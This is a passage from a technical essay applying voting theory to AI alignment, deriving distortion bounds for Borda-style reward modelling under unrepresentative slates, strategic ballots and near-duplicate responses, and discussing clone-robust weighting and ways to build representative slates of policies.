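Now suppose that, at every distance from ô, the share of candidates farther away is at most κ times the share of voters farther away. Representative candidates have κ = 1. The condition is then true as soon as H(r) is below 1/(2 + κ). Let r̂ be the distance at which this first happens. At least a share 1/(2 + κ) of the voters are r̂ or more from ô, so r̂ is at most (2 + κ)c(ô), and

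$$c(w)\le c(\hat o)+3\hat r\le (7+3\kappa)\,c(\hat o)$$

For long slates, the limit on expected distortion is therefore about 10 at κ = 1 and 16 at κ = 3. Shorter slates vary more from draw to draw, which raises the average.

The more direct proof, which gave Borda a bound of 5, also gives a tighter bound here. It showed that the winner's social cost is at most 3c(ô) + 2a, where a is the candidates' average distance from ô. If κ bounds the mismatch at every distance, a is on average at most κc(ô), so expected distortion is at most 3 + 2κ for any number of candidates.

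Some growth in distortion with κ is unavoidable, as the earlier example of a hub with many outlying places shows. If the outlying places hold just over 1/(2 + κ) of the voters and κ times that share of the candidates, an outlying candidate wins with a distortion of about 2 + κ. At κ = 3, for example, about 20% of the voters and 60% of the candidates are outside the hub.

| κ | Distortion in the hub example | Limit from the direct proof | Limit from the two balls |
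|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 | 37 |

In the hub example with κ = 3, Copeland would elect a hub candidate, who beats the Borda winner with 80% of the vote. The Borda winner benefits from the many other outlying candidates, much as the favored candidate benefited from the decoys in the earlier example.

The number κ depends on where the candidates are, not on how varied they are. If a model always gives the same response and that response is at ô, κ is 0. If the response is 2 away from ô and only a tenth of the voters are that far out, κ is 10. The lack of variety that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore harmful to the extent that the models' responses cluster far from ô, where there are few voters. Their data do not measure distances, so we cannot calculate κ from them.

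In the utility model, the limit Alipour and Goyal prove for Borda holds for any slate, but it compares the winner only with the best option on that slate.

### Bad candidates and dishonest ballots

The two-ball argument gives larger limits on the distortion than the direct proof, but it covers cases that the direct proof does not. The condition A + 2H < 1 only has to hold at one distance, so a few absurd candidates do not invalidate the argument, however far away they are. Suppose a tenth of a long slate is gibberish and the rest matches the voters. Then κ is infinite, because some candidates are farther out than any voter. But the condition still holds once H is below about 0.31, which limits the distortion to about 10.7. If half the slate is gibberish, the limit is 16.

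The argument also allows for some strategic voting. Cheng and colleagues assume honest rankings, but their proof already lets voters outside the inner ball cast the most harmful ballots possible. If a further share t of the voters, anywhere in the space, may rank the candidates however they like, the condition becomes A + 2(H + t) < 1, and the limit becomes

$$1+\frac{3(2+\kappa)}{1-2t}$$

With representative candidates, the limit rises from 10 to 12.25 if a tenth of the voters are dishonest, and to 19 if a quarter are. The guarantee disappears as the dishonest share approaches one half. Everyone else still has to rank honestly, so the guarantee does not protect against a population in which most people vote tactically.

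When voters write the candidate policies, some have a reason to vote dishonestly, because an author can help her own policy by ranking its strongest rival last. Cembrano and Shahkarami point to research on impartial rules for choosing among peers, which remove this incentive. When there are few policies, the simplest protection is to exclude their authors from voting. If 20 people out of 1,000 wrote the policies, this removes only 2% of the ballots, though authors may still have allies among the remaining voters.

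### Near-duplicate responses

Adding three rewordings of the direct answer to the medical question moved that answer ahead of the one with warnings, although nobody had changed their mind. This can happen by accident if a model produces many paraphrases, and anyone who can add responses to the dataset can do it deliberately.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what a training method should do instead. If we add a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the other responses should hardly change. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails this requirement. Their remedy is the weighting mentioned earlier, where w(y) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to y. The rewards then maximize

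$$\sum_{a\ne c} w(a)\,w(c)\,p(a,c)\log\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(c)\bigr)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2$$

where p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c, and λ sets a small penalty on large rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method meets their requirement as long as similar responses get similar judgments from each annotator.

Another experiment used AI-written answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted method's. This supports the theory, but one prompt and simulated annotators are weak evidence of how often duplicates cause trouble in real training. The weighted method also still counts two paraphrases as separate answers if the chosen measure of closeness puts them far apart.

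Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without weights. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how close they are to the original.

Removing the effect of duplicates does not make a slate representative, because the weights depend on the space of responses and not on the annotators. Suppose that possible responses lie on a line from 0 to 10, and all the annotators lie between 0 and 1. The slate has responses at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a nonsensical one at 10. The nonsensical response gets 45% of the weight because no other response is near it, and the response at 1 gets 47.5%. The responses at 0 and 0.5 share the remaining 7.5%, although most of the annotators are closest to one of them.

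A developer could instead weight each response by the share of annotators who rank it first. This makes the opponents in the Borda score resemble the annotators, whatever slate the developer started with. The direct proof works for weighted opponents, and it also works with o, the best candidate on the slate, in place of ô. The average distance a is now the average distance from o to an annotator's first choice. By the triangle inequality, that first choice is no farther from o than the annotator's own distance from o plus her distance from her first choice, which is no more than her distance from o. So a is at most 2c(o), and

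$$c(w)\le 3\,c(o)+2a\le 7\,c(o)$$

This holds for any slate of candidates, even one not drawn at random. Like the calculation with κ, it extends the earlier proof and is not a published theorem. The limit is worse than Copeland's limit of 5, but the rule stays close to ordinary reward modelling, because a developer can apply it by sampling opponents in proportion to how many first-place rankings each receives.

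In the medical example, 60% of annotators rank the direct answer first, 40% rank the answer with warnings first, and nobody ranks refusal first. The weighted scores are 0.54 for the direct answer and 0.44 for the one with warnings. Adding rewordings of the direct answer doesn't change either score, because they divide its first places among themselves. But the weights change the winner on the original slate, where the answer with warnings won without them because of its wins over refusal. The weights also require annotators to see the whole slate, because pairwise comparisons alone don't reveal first choices.

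### When every voter is a candidate

The most representative slate contains one policy from every member of the population. Researchers call this peer selection because the usual examples are groups electing one of their own members.

In this case Plurality Matching has a distortion of at most 2, and Gkatzelis and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can do much better. They split an even number m of people into two equal groups. Everyone ranks herself first, then the rest of her own group, then the other group. The rankings do not distinguish the groups, so suppose that the rule elects someone from the left group. The people in the right group may all be at one point, with everyone in the left group 1 away from that point and 1 away from one another. The winner's total distance from the others is then m − 1, while anyone in the right group has a total of m/2. The distortion is

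$$2-\frac{2}{m}$$

which is 1.8 for ten people and 1.98 for a hundred.

Borda's limit of 5 applies to peer selection, and the hub example shows that this limit cannot fall below 3 for large groups. Borda therefore still does worse than the best rules when everyone is a candidate.

The longer slate also requires many more comparisons. By the earlier formula, estimating Borda scores to within 0.05 takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 policies and about 13,400 for 20. A random slate of 20 has an expected distortion of at most 4.7, measured against ô, so the longer slate can improve the guarantee only a little. However, the limit for 20 policies is an average over draws, and an unlucky draw can be worse.

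A developer might also offer several policies and let each user pick one. Cembrano and Shahkarami show that how users benefit from the set makes a large difference. Suppose first that a person's cost is her total distance from all k members of the chosen group, as it would be if she met each of the policies equally often. If n people are on a line, a good rule is to choose the k in the middle. Let h be half the number of people left out, rounded down. The rule's distortion then never exceeds

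$$\frac{2n-2\sqrt{2hn}}{k}$$

With 100 people, this is about 1.03 for a group of 10 and 1.17 for a group of 50.

If each person instead uses only the policy nearest to her, no rule based on rankings has bounded distortion for two or more policies, even on a line with every voter a candidate. For example, suppose two policies must be chosen for 500 people at 0, 500 people at 1, and a single person farther to the right. If the single person is at 2.1, the best choice is one policy from each crowd, and leaving out a crowd makes the total distance between people and their nearest policies about 500 times as large. If she is a million away, leaving her out adds far more distance than leaving out a crowd. The rankings are the same in both cases. A developer who wants to serve different users with different policies therefore needs some information about the strength of preferences, such as ratings.

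### Building a representative slate

Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, even though the prompt named neither value.

They also tested four standard alignment methods on prompts from PRISM, a public dataset that contains responses from 21 models. All four methods struggled to steer a model towards the values in question when they used the original responses, but did substantially better with responses that a single model had written as a set. The models evidently could express these values but rarely did so by default. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) also got more varied responses of similar quality by asking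 for several at once or one after another, though they measured variety in wording and reasoning rather than in values.

A diverse slate can still be unrepresentative. If one response in four expresses a view that only 5% of the annotators hold, and everyone else is close to ô, then κ is 5 and Borda's limit is 13. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were near the middle, so a slate with one response from each extreme would overrepresent the extremes. Writing the responses as a set also makes them depend on one another. This is harmless if annotators rank each set as its own slate, but pooling pairs from different sets can break the link between reward modelling and Borda.

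To get the proportions right, a developer could draw people at random and have each of them write a policy. The participants in the CoVal study already wrote criteria for judging responses. A developer could pick 20 such statements at random and have one model answer under each. The written policies need not be perfect. If a policy is on average a distance e from its author's true position, the candidates' average distance from ô is at most c(ô) + e, and Borda's expected distortion is at most

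$$5+\frac{2e}{c(\hat o)}$$

The limit is 6 when the writing error is half the typical disagreement in the population. The more serious risk is that only people with strong views agree to write, because the slate would then not come from a random sample.

A developer could fit policies to people's choices instead of asking them to write. Fitting a separate model to each person takes more data than most people provide. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place all users in a shared space with few dimensions and locate each one from a handful of comparisons. They also describe one that fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the annotators' vote shares on every pair. Candidates drawn from such a set may not be representative, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, every pair was tied whether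 half the people favored A and half C, or half favored B and half C. Reward models fitted to those ties could represent the wrong people. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the mix of people under certain assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

Applied work on voting and AI has mostly used models of people as voters instead of candidates. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The candidates were organizations that needed food, so the project provides little evidence about slates of policies.

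In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Anson Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda usually gives the same result on predicted preferences as on true ones. Rules such as Copeland, which follow pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent order, are less reliable. This favors Borda when models stand in for the voters, although an unrepresentative slate of candidates favors Copeland.

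*Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, treats policies as candidates. It adapts Borda to the set of all policies an AI system could follow in a given environment, so that each person scores a policy by the volume of policies they like less. Each policy is therefore compared with policies spread evenly over everything the system could do, including ones nobody would want, so the guarantee for representative candidates doesn't apply.

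None of these projects compares a slate drawn from the voters with one sampled from a language model. That comparison would need two random groups from the same population, one to write the policies and one to rank both slates. The second group would also have to rate how much they like each response, because rankings alone cannot show which slate produced the better winner.
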